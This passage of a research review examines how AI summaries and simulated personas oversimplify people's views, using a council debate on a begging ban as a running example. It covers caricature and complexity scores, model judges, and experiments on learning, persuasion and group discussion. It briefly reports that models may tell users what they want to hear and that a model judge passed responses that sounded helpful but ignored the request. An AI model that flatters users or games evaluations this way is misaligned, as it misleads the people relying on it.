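The first part of the test, *individuation*, measures whether the persona makes any difference. The researchers train a simple classifier on the embeddings of 80% of the letters about bus fares, then check how often it correctly picks out the rough sleeper's letters from the rest. If its accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing, the persona can't be distinguished and so isn't a caricature.

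The second part, *exaggeration*, measures whether the persona has crowded out the topic. The researchers find the words that distinguish the letters with no set topic from those by "a person", and use their embeddings to draw a line from "bus fares" to "rough sleeper". They then calculate where each set of letters falls along it:

> exaggeration = (a − b) ÷ (c − b)

Here *a* is the average position of the rough sleeper's letters about fares, *b* is that of the ordinary letters about fares, and *c* is that of the rough sleeper's letters on no particular topic. If *a* is 0.1, *b* is −0.2 and *c* is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the rough sleeper's letters about fares read much like those on no particular topic.

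Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas with GPT-4. In simulated interviews, the classifier was over 95% accurate for every persona, so individuation did little to separate good simulations from bad ones. Measuring exaggeration was more useful. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and it was greater for broad topics such as health than for specific ones.

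The measure missed some obvious stereotypes. When GPT-4 was given no topic, its simulated woman wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner, yet the simulated women had low caricature scores. The measure could also mistake a real concern for a caricature, because some rough sleepers really would connect bus fares with their housing. Without human letters for comparison, it can't distinguish a real concern from an exaggerated one.

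Later researchers have reused and extended this approach. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of agents, includes the caricature test among the results to be reproduced. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more detailed descriptions made personas harder to tell apart. This complicates the idea of individuation, since a persona could appear free of caricature because it had lost its distinctive traits.

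Michailidis and colleagues also studied how their personas, which were based on survey respondents, interacted by putting up to 500 of them on a simulated social network. With every partisan statement included, supporters of the two parties hardly connected. Removing a few of those statements brought links between the parties close to the level in real Twitter networks, but adding non-political interests to the personas did not reduce the divide. The researchers stress that matching real networks on one measure doesn't show that the individual personas are realistic.

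### Scoring how a text connects perspectives

*Integrative complexity* is a score for how far a text recognises several perspectives and connects them. Psychologists developed it to study people's writing, including diplomatic messages and political speeches. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (Robertson, Aiello and Quercia, 2019) describes its seven levels.

| Score | Perspectives | Connections |
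|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one | None |
| 2 | Some recognition that others differ | None |
| 3 | At least two, stated openly | None |
| 4 | At least two | Suggested but not stated |
| 5 | At least two | A new perspective connects them all |
| 6 | At least two | Highly developed |
| 7 | At least two | An overarching perspective explains in detail how they relate |

"Ban begging near schools" would score 1. "A ban would reassure children, but it would hurt people who have nowhere to go" would probably score 3. "If the shelter opens first, a ban could reassure children without punishing people who have nowhere to go" might reach 5. If a letter scored 5 and its summary scored 1, the summary would have lost one of the perspectives and the connection between them. A summary is likely to score somewhat lower anyway, because longer texts tend to get higher scores.

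Scorers need several weeks of training, so researchers have tried to automate the work. One tool, AutoIC, counts weighted keywords, but it ignores keywords that signal connections unless it finds enough signs of different perspectives. Robertson and colleagues added grammatical features, since the score is meant to reflect how people argue more than what they argue about. On 30 official test texts, their tool's combined score for precision and recall was almost 25% higher than that of earlier tools, although AutoIC's estimates were closer to the correct level on average.

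The automated tools did worst at the levels where texts start to connect perspectives. In cross-validation on the training texts, AutoIC identified only 5 of the 37 texts at level 4 and 1 of the 20 at level 5. A council using such a tool might not notice when a summary turned a connected argument into a list.

Even an expert's score can't show whether a summary is faithful. If a resident simply wants begging banned, an accurate summary should score 1, but a summary in which the model invented a thoughtful compromise would score higher.

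### When a model does the checking

Most of these tests require reading many texts, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on their 15 political questions. They gave the model a person's written opinion and ratings of other answers, then had it predict that person's rating of a new answer. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 they got by using the average of the person's other ratings as the prediction.

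The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between people's and the judge's coverage scores for the models. But the researchers replaced human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking still came from people. Comparing all eight of the judge's published scores with the human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked seventh in people's ratings and first in Gemini's.

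Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, because models can share a bias toward polished text and agree on the wrong answer. In Anthropic's evaluation, two models from different companies agreed on 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. Yet Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

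A model used as a judge may also react to changes that don't matter. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was to blame in 2,939 personal disputes. Retelling a dispute from a different point of view changed the verdict 24.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. Summaries make the same kind of change when they turn "I would support" into "the resident supports". The study tested judgments of blame, so it only suggests that judgments of a summary's accuracy might shift in the same way.

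Models also seem to be poor substitutes for human judges in Turing tests. Jones found that they were significantly worse than people at telling human from AI speakers in conversation transcripts.

A council can easily test a judge by damaging some summaries on purpose. It could take an accurate summary of the resident's letter, delete "only if the shelter places open first", edit the remaining text so it still reads naturally, and have the judge score both versions. If the scores were the same, the council would know not to rely on the judge to find missing conditions.

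## What readers understand and conclude after an AI summary

Suppose a councillor reads a summary of residents' letters that leaves out the condition that a shelter must open before a ban starts. The councillor may learn less about what residents think than they would have from the letters. They may also adopt the summary's slant and become keener on a ban. Less obviously, they may reason less fully about other people's views, and be unable to explain why someone who supports a ban would vote against one that starts before the shelter opens.

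An AI summary can affect what readers learn, what they believe and how they reason, but these effects don't always occur together. A reader could remember every fact in a one-sided summary and still be swayed by its slant, or forget most of a fair one without changing their mind. Researchers have tested learning and the effect of slant fairly directly, but there is less evidence on reasoning. Most of the experiments also compare texts that differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect comes from oversimplification.

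### Learning from a summary or from links

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) describes the largest set of experiments on learning, seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend advice.

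People who used ChatGPT spent less time learning than people who used web search and said they had learned fewer new things, according to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026). They also put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. Another 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports.

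Melumad and Yun tested whether ChatGPT's answers led to shallower knowledge simply because they contained fewer facts than the websites. They had 1,979 people type a single query and gave all of them the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The summary still led to shallower knowledge by the researchers' measures.

Lost content therefore can't be the whole explanation. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine information themselves. If so, the councillor could understand the letters less well from a summary than from reading them, even if the summary kept every resident's conditions and doubts.

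Adding links to sources didn't solve the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people, ChatGPT's answers came with links, but only about one in four participants clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who commented on the research, doesn't think people need to give up language models, because those who follow the links or check the facts could get some of the benefits of searching.

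The main weakness of these experiments is that they measured knowledge by what participants reported and the advice they wrote. A person who writes short advice may still know a lot. The independent ratings partly address this problem, although raters may just prefer longer advice. Hedrih adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to work hard. The results also may not carry over to a dispute about begging, because growing vegetables is a practical subject and nobody's point of view was at stake.

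### Do weaker readers gain from summaries?

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) measured understanding more directly, by testing readers, in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*. They recruited 228 people aged 18 to 22 in the United States and analysed the results of 195, after removing those with very low scores or unusual reading times. Each participant read five passages from the ACT, a US college entrance test, and answered ten multiple-choice questions on each passage without being able to look back at it. They read one passage without help and each of the other four with a different AI tool. One tool replaced the passage with a summary, two were chatbots that appeared beside the full passage, and the fourth turned the passage into an outline.

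The researchers concluded that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. They had divided people by their scores on the passage they read without help. With a summary, the weaker group's average rose from 45% to 55%, while the stronger group's fell from 83% to 67%.

Much of this pattern could come from luck. Someone who usually gets six questions right might get only four on an unfamiliar subject. That score would put them in the weaker group, but they would probably do better on the next passage with or without a summary. People who reached the stronger group by luck would tend to do worse. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, would make every tool seem to help the weaker group and harm the stronger one, as all four did.

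Etkin and colleagues also grouped people by their scores on college entrance tests taken up to five years earlier, so luck on the unaided passage can't affect this grouping.

| Group | Original passage | AI summary | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entrance-test scores | 66.2% | 61.5% | −4.7 |
| Had not taken a test | 62.1% | 56.8% | −5.3 |
| Higher entrance-test scores | 76.5% | 67.6% | −8.9 |

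The weaker readers' gain disappears. Only the highest group's fall is statistically significant, but the falls could differ by this much by chance, so this doesn't show that summaries harm skilled readers more than others. Across all 195 people, the average was about 69% with the original and 62% with the summary.

The two groups with lower or no test scores did significantly better with one of the chatbots, which asked them questions about the passage, than with the passage alone. This fits Melumad and Yun's idea that people learn by doing some of the work, but those readers also had the full passage, unlike the summary group.

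The questions were written for the full passages, so the summaries were at a disadvantage whenever they left out a tested detail. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) attributes the skilled readers' losses to such omissions. Overall scores can't confirm that, or show whether a missing detail was trivial or a condition that would change a reader's conclusion. The summaries came from GPT-4 in March 2024, and newer models might keep more of what matters.

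### Adopting the summary's slant

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a one-sided summary changes people's opinions. The 2,004 US adults in the study each saw a mock page of search results on one of four issues: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

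About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary of them, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each summary moved people towards the position it presented, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits only | Harms only |
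|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act, such as drinking raw milk | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on a related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average person past about 60% of those who saw no summary. Xu and colleagues report effects on all three outcomes because their main test covered both kinds of summary together. On their own, the summaries of benefits had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. This does not show that warnings are more persuasive, because the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in strength.

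Summaries of harms changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference for summaries of benefits was 0.10, which was not significant. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy views. Summaries of benefits influenced attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the issue, but familiarity made no clear difference for summaries of harms. People who trusted AI more also tended to move further on several outcomes. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which may have affected those ratings.

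Everything in the summaries was also in the search results. Selecting four of the twelve results was therefore enough to change people's attitudes, even with the opposing results on the same page. If a summary of residents' letters included only the arguments for a ban, it might still influence the councillor even with the letters underneath.

The researchers deliberately made these summaries one-sided, so the study doesn't show how often real summaries mislead people. It also didn't compare them with balanced summaries or ones written by a person. Repeating any four results in a prominent box might have had the same effect, whoever wrote the text. Participants couldn't click on the results. They also gave their opinions straight away, so the shifts may not have lasted.

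A chatbot can influence choices through its framing alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending after using a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue around particular values. Although the researchers controlled the content, the framing changed people's budgets. When the framing clashed with their values, some people became more attached to their original choice. A slanted summary could therefore push readers in opposite directions, and averaging their responses would hide some of the change.

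### Decisions after summarised reviews

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a small experiment on readers that Alessa and colleagues added to a later version of their study of changes in tone. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review.

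UC San Diego says people who read the AI summaries were "32% more likely" to buy. The difference was actually 32 percentage points, meaning they were about 62% more likely to say they would buy. But the researchers chose summaries that changed the tone of a review drastically, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier tests by Alessa and colleagues, only 1.4 to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. If 2% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, overall purchases would rise by less than one point.

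Smaller changes may matter more because they are more common. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan found that real AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. This slant would mislead people most when they are choosing among poor hotels. Summaries don't always make reviews more positive, though. In the product reviews Alessa and colleagues studied, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

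*The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (2025) analysed data from two Chinese shopping platforms and found that summaries made people decide faster and hesitate less. This saves shoppers time when the summary is accurate, but gives them less chance to notice when it isn't.

### Reasoning about other people's views

Researchers could test whether summaries weaken people's reasoning by asking readers to write down the best reasons on each side. Scorers who didn't know what each person had read could count the opposing reasons, or rate the answers for integrative complexity. Most of the available evidence is less direct.

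*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes one of the more closely related experiments, in which people researched a question online with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but search engine users appeared to engage with the research in more depth. The same review describes undergraduates who said ChatGPT made them more engaged, yet did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. People's reports of how hard they are thinking may therefore be unreliable.

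*Generative AI summarization tools and deep reading comprehension among Chinese university students* relies partly on students' own reports, which is a weakness. Among 608 undergraduates, those who used summary tools more said they less often connected ideas, thought of examples and put points in their own words. They also had lower comprehension scores. The study did not detect this link among highly motivated students. It was not an experiment, so the link may exist because students who find reading difficult use more summaries.

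Al-Refai and colleagues report similar findings for AI tools in general. In a study by Gerlich, people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. Knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues said they spent less effort on analysis and more on managing the AI's output, particularly when they trusted it. Neither result shows that AI caused people to think less well.

Some evidence points the other way. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025 on language models in education. On average, using the models was associated with better knowledge and moderately better higher-order reasoning. The review treats these findings as provisional because the research is young and its methods vary. The findings also cover education in general, where a model may set exercises or give feedback, rather than summaries of people's views. A student could improve at physics with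 an AI tutor and still be unable to explain why a neighbour opposes a begging ban.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

Melumad and Yun compared AI summaries with links, and Etkin and colleagues compared them with passages that most participants could read reasonably well. AI texts do better when they are compared with harder originals. In *From complexity to clarity*, people who read simple texts by GPT understood the science better than people who read complex texts from the journal *PNAS*. They also wrote in more detail, and language models rated their summaries as more accurate. Melumad and Yun, by contrast, found that people who had used a language model wrote sparser advice.

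In *ReLay* (2026), 50 participants understood more when they used an interactive AI system to get summaries than when they read plain-language summaries written by people, even though the AI summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398. The benefit may have come from being able to ask questions, but participants who sent more or longer messages did not gain noticeably more. A study this small could easily have missed a link between messaging and understanding.

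| AI text compared with | Understanding or knowledge |
|---|---|
| Links to websites (Melumad and Yun) | Worse with AI |
| Full passages from a college entrance test (Etkin and colleagues) | Worse with AI |
| Complex scientific texts (*From complexity to clarity*) | Better with AI |
| Plain-language summaries by people (*ReLay*) | Better with AI |

These studies used different tests and different AI tools, so the comparison alone doesn't explain their results. The results don't contradict one another, because a summary can contain less than its source and still teach more to people who struggle to follow the source. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which summaries helped people remember information and apply it to related subjects better than full texts did.

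Many people who read a summary would otherwise read nothing. Suppose the council publishes a long report on the residents' letters, and 10% of the town reads it. These readers can answer 80% of questions about it, and everyone else can answer 30% from general knowledge, so the town's average is 35%. Now suppose the council publishes a summary instead, and 60% of the town reads it, including everyone who would have read the report. If these readers can answer 60% of the questions, the town's average rises to 48%.

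The town as a whole now knows more, although the people who would have read the report know less. If the summary leaves out the condition about the shelter, the share of people who learn about it from the council falls from 10% to zero. The average score would still rise, because only one of many questions is about the condition. But 60% of the town would have read that some residents support a ban without learning that this support depends on the shelter, and on that point they might be worse informed than if they had read nothing.

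The right comparison therefore depends on the reader. For a resident with no time to read the report, the summary should be compared with what they already know. For a councillor who has to vote on the ban, the comparison is with reading the letters, or a summary by an official who has read them. It is less clear what an AI answer replaces for people searching online. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) discusses findings consistent with language models encouraging individuals to explore more, but notes that little is known about how the models change people's use of the wider web.

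### An experiment that would isolate flattening

None of these studies changed only the qualifications in a text. Melumad and Yun kept the facts the same but changed the format. Etkin and colleagues' summaries left out details of every kind, while Xu and colleagues' left out one side of the argument. Peters and colleagues came closer with their study of generic claims but did not test how people would reason with them.

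A better experiment would give people two summaries with the same facts, positions and length, and remove the qualifications from only one. Part of each summary might read as follows.

| With qualifications | Without qualifications |
|---|---|
| One resident supports a ban near the schools, but only if the shelter opens first. | One resident supports a ban near the schools, and mentions the shelter that will open. |
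| Another opposes a ban, unless the new street wardens turn out to make no difference. | Another opposes a ban, and writes about the new street wardens and what they do. |

Both versions of each sentence have 15 words and mention the same subjects. The experiment needs conditions on both sides of the argument. Removing only the condition about the shelter would make the summary more favourable to a ban, and that slant could then explain any change in opinion. Before the experiment, a separate group should check that the two summaries seem equally balanced and equally easy to read.

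The researchers would randomly assign people to read one of the two summaries, the full letters or nothing. The last two groups would let them check whether either summary was better than the full letters or no text. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so four groups would require about 1,600 people. Testing several issues would be better than testing one, in case the result depended on something peculiar to begging.

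Each effect would need its own test:

- For learning, participants would answer questions about facts that appear in both summaries. They would also predict how each resident would respond if the shelter were delayed or the wardens failed.
- For slant, they would give their own opinion of the ban before and after reading.
- For reasoning, they would write the strongest case for the side they oppose, and scorers who didn't know which text they had read would count the reasons and rate how well they connected them.

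Repeating the tests a week later would show whether any differences last. Suppose both groups remembered the facts equally well, but people who read the summary without qualifications were worse at predicting the residents' reactions. That would be good evidence that oversimplifying a view harms understanding even when readers learn just as many facts and don't change their minds.

The experiment might also find no difference. Laypeople in the study of generic claims read even past-tense findings as applying widely, so they might overlook an "only if" too. In that case, putting the qualifications back into a summary would help little unless something also made readers notice them.

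## What happens to group discussion

Discussion can correct a bad summary or spread its mistakes. Suppose 12 residents meet to discuss the begging ban after reading a summary of the town's 100 letters. If the summary leaves out the condition about the shelter, someone who wrote it may be in the room to mention it. If not, all 12 may spend the evening on the wrong question. Oversimplified text could make the meeting worse in at least three ways.

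| Route | What might happen at the meeting | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| People answer a view nobody holds | Residents argue against driving beggars out of town, which no letter proposed | Whether readers misjudge how opinion divides, but not whether they go on to argue with the wrong view |
| Dissenters are missing from the record | Someone who wants the shelter first finds no trace of that view and stays quiet | Whether summaries represent minorities less well, but not what the dissenters do next |
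| Everyone starts from the same wording | Speakers repeat the summary's points and never get to reasons outside it | Whether comments resemble the summary, but not whether the thinking behind them does |

### Misjudging the group

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the first route, in an experiment with 144 people and simulated online discussions. Narrative summaries made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. For example, if 80 comments opposed a ban and 20 supported it, a summary with one paragraph for each side could make the two sides look equal in size.

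Giving readers the percentages who agreed and disagreed pushed them towards the majority more than reading the comments alone did. A council that publishes these numbers may therefore add to the pressure to conform, but leaving them out may mislead residents about one another's views. Readers changed their opinions less after a narrative summary, which isn't necessarily a loss, because someone who moves towards a view only because it is popular has learned no new reason for it.

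The readers misjudged how many people took each side. To test the first route fully, researchers would need to present a summary that misstated what people thought, then hold a live discussion and count the replies to views that nobody present held.

The evidence for the second route covers what summaries leave out, but not how people then behave in discussion. Tests of 18 models found that their summaries represented minority opinions slightly less well than other opinions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that people have good reason to feel a process has failed them if its summary omits what they wrote or claims a consensus they never joined. That is plausible, but these people might either go quiet at the meeting or speak up because the omission annoyed them. An experiment could settle this by randomly choosing which dissenters'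 views to include in the summary, then recording how often each dissenter spoke and whether anyone took up their point.

### Better comments, closer to the summary

The third route has been tested most directly. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media, where people could join the conversation. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. But people engaged less with the conversations, and their comments became closer in meaning to the summaries.

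Heseltine and colleagues conclude that the summaries acted as anchors for the discussion. At the residents' meeting, comments might resemble a summary because people have understood the issue and are keeping to the point, or because they have stopped looking for anything else. If the summary mentioned frightened children and crowded pavements but not the shelter, residents could make clear, courteous and well-argued comments about children and pavements without anyone mentioning the shelter.

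The fall in engagement is just as hard to interpret. Dissenters may have left because they didn't see their views in the summary, which would support the second route, or people may have learned what they wanted from it and moved on. A summary written by a person might have similar effects. Social media also differs from a meeting, where people can't skip one another's comments and a facilitator can ask who disagrees.

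### Do people who write alike think alike?

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the much broader argument that when millions of people use the same few models, their language, perspectives and ways of reasoning become more alike, which deprives groups of the variety they need to solve problems. Grimmett, who reported on the work for the University of Southern California, says it appeared as an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026.

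The evidence that models make people's writing more alike is fairly strong. The review describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food. Those who had a model's help produced essays closer to those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. In another study it describes, by Anderson and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were less varied in meaning than the ideas people produced unaided. Sourati, Dehghani and others had also found that writing style was becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. Those trends are weaker evidence than the experiments, because other things about Reddit and science changed in the same years.

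The claim about thought depends on more inference. The closest evidence is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote social media posts with a model set up to favour one side. Their own survey answers afterwards moved towards that side. This shows that attitudes changed, but not that people's views became more alike. If one resident rates the ban 2 out of 10 and another rates it 8, and a slanted model moves both up by a point, they are still six points apart.

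The review's claims about reasoning go furthest beyond the data. Many models now work through a problem in written steps before answering, and Sourati and colleagues see a risk that users will come to treat this as the correct way to think. They list the lack of long-term studies among the field's open questions.

Researchers could look for changes in thought with sorting tasks, which don't rely on prose that a model may have helped to write. The review mentions that Menominee children in the United States often group animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Repeating tasks like this over several years with heavy and light users of chatbots would be a much better test than studying their essays.

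### When a chatbot's influence resembles deliberation

When a model changes people's minds, they may have learned something, so the influence isn't necessarily harmful. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) evaluates such influence by comparing it with that of *deliberative polls*. In these polls, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts, then answers the survey again.

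The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned three quarters of them to discuss one of the topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest chatted about travel. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

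Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more support after the chats. This association was significant for both US political issues and questions about how chatbots should behave, but was absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had about the same influence, though people found some less accurate and enjoyable than others.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's influence can be benign, at least if deliberative polls change minds mainly through information and argument. It shows less about whether the models oversimplified the issues. The association concerns which proposals gained the most support, so it would be no weaker if the chats had also raised support for every proposal by an extra point. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt also accept in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model might move people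 in the right direction with faulty arguments or only one side of the story. Someone who heard only the case for nuclear power could end up agreeing with a well-informed assembly. The study recorded people's positions but not the considerations behind them.

The chats differed from the polls in one important way. The table shows changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Change | Deliberative polls | Chats with a model |
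|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that a chat includes nobody from the other party. In a deliberative poll, Republicans and Democrats at the same table may hear from each other why a policy matters to them.

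The spread of opinion rose after people spent ten minutes with a chatbot. It should have fallen if the conversations pulled everyone towards the same view, so this is evidence against the worry that chatbots make people think alike, though only modest evidence because the conversations were short. The result also doesn't show that chatbots push people apart, because the rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group.

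### Speaking for people who are not in the room

Models can also bring in views that a group would otherwise miss. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this at a three-day assembly on how a university should cut its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates were student volunteers, most of whom already cared about the environment, so the discussion lacked staff, local businesses and people with little interest in the subject.

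The tool transcribed the delegates' conversation and used GPT-4o to invent three people the decision might affect, such as a facilities worker or a small-shop owner, each with a short biography. The delegates chose one and read what that person disagreed with and thought was missing, then discussed whether to take it into account. The tool could also write a question for that person to ask a panel of experts.

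Delegates agreed most strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives, with an average rating of 6.2, apparently out of 7. One called it a source of "blind spots on demand". Several treated the personas much like real people. One explained that Tony, a shop owner, did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it, which describes Tony's view better than "opposes the policy" would.

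The personas' questions were less popular, with an average of 5.4, because delegates found them too general or had already thought of them. Most did not reach the expert panel, though questions about the cost to small businesses did. The questions may have been bland partly because the model was instructed to keep them "relatively general" and not too specific to the persona's background. The same model might have produced better questions with more specific instructions.

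Delegates' reported empathy for people who disagreed with them also rose by 0.68 points from before the assembly. Fulay and Roy caution that other discussions that day could explain this. They had no comparison group, such as students playing the same roles without AI, and they did not ask any shop owners or facilities staff whether the personas represented them. The ratings show that students found the personas useful, but the personas could still be wrong.

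One delegate feared that such a tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting the people themselves. In the begging debate, a simulated rough sleeper might prompt residents to ask where rough sleepers keep their belongings. If the council then felt no need to invite a real rough sleeper, nobody at the meeting could say whether that was the right question to ask.

### Does automatic synthesis remove useful effort?

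Group members usually produce a summary by comparing what they heard, arguing about wording and noticing who objects. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney et al., 2026) argues that this work is part of an assembly's purpose. It names seven capacities that people build through practice and lose without it, including examining their own values, listening and reaching a shared judgement. Practitioners describe a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions when organisers give a transcript to a language model and hand the result back to the group as "what you said".

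They object to AI that does the work in people's place. They approve of a tool that points out perspectives the group has overlooked, but not of personas that replace the testimony of real people. *The Empty Chair* could be either, depending on whether the organisers could have invited a shop owner. They also accept a draft summary that a facilitator checks and the group then revises. But Heseltine and colleagues' results suggest that, even then, a group that starts from a draft may stay close to it.

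The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Individuals seem to learn less from an AI summary than from searching for themselves. Sourati and colleagues also describe a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with a model remembered less. Those who wrote alone first and consulted a model later stayed more engaged. Among human forums, the DRI rose most after group-building work. None of these studies compared a group that wrote its own summary with one that received a machine's summary.

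*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a field experiment at the University of Turku in Finland. In April 2026, 470 students met online in 86 small groups for about two hours to recommend how the university should handle AI in its courses. Some groups used AI to learn about the topic, some used it to combine their members' viewpoints, some did both, and some did neither. This lets the researchers separate the effects of help with information from those of help with synthesis. They planned to compare the groups' knowledge, changes of attitude and trust, as well as how members judged the discussion and its results.

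Students liked the event, but the published results do not yet show whether AI improved or harmed it. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, report that students rated their chance to express their opinions 9.0 out of 10 and the fairness of the drafting 8.4. But these averages combine all the groups, and the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study* explains that only some had AI agents. The final report leaves the effects of AI to a later publication, and ECPR's *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Democratic Innovations* (2026) lists the experiment among the papers for a conference panel on 11 September.

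Even the full results may not be conclusive. If the researchers divided the groups evenly, about 43 had help with synthesis and 43 did not. For anything measured once per group, such as the quality of its recommendations, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one. Two hours is also too short to show whether people lose a skill through lack of practice.

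### Letting many more people take part

The main reply to the argument about effort is that very few people get the chance to make it. An assembly has room for perhaps 200 people. Weinberg argues that AI makes structured discussion possible among tens of thousands, and cites Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a contested use of land. Reading them all would take one official over 130 hours, at two minutes each.

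But analysing 4,000 responses is different from holding a discussion among 4,000 people, because the residents of Fort Collins could give their views without hearing a reply. This kind of synthesis replaces little useful effort by residents, who would not have read thousands of responses anyway, though it may replace some by officials. Weinberg accepts that it also tends to lose uncommon views.

The two sides disagree less if residents argue and write a statement at each table, and a model only combines the statements. This would keep most of the effort that Chwalisz and colleagues value, and some of the Habermas Machine's developers have proposed something similar. With 1,000 residents at tables of ten and 50 words from each table, the statements would come to 5,000 words, which everyone could read in about 20 minutes without any synthesis. With 10,000 residents, reading them would take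 more than three hours, so the case for using a model is much stronger. At Turku, the organisers condensed the groups' 258 recommendations into six messages but also gave the university the originals.

Low, Duys and colleagues note that AI-mediated discussion still takes each participant a lot of time, and they have built Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. Chwalisz and colleagues consider it harmful to have agents exchange arguments in people's place. On a platform like Habermolt, the resident's agent could present the condition about the shelter to every other agent in town. A neighbour's agent might reply that the shelter had lost its funding, but the resident could reconsider only if the platform passed on the reply and the resident took the time to read it.

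## What keeps more of a view intact, and what it costs

Several easy fixes have proved unreliable. A higher temperature makes nonsense more likely, replacing identity labels with names helps only some personas, and asking for accuracy often makes a summary's claims broader. Other remedies have done better in tests, though most improve one thing and make another worse. The council could change its prompts and procedures now, but changes to a model's training are usually up to its developer.

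### Keeping a condition without adding words

A summary can be more faithful without being longer. The faulty summary of the resident's letter and the rewrite below it are both 28 words long.

| Summary | Parts of the letter kept |
|---|---|
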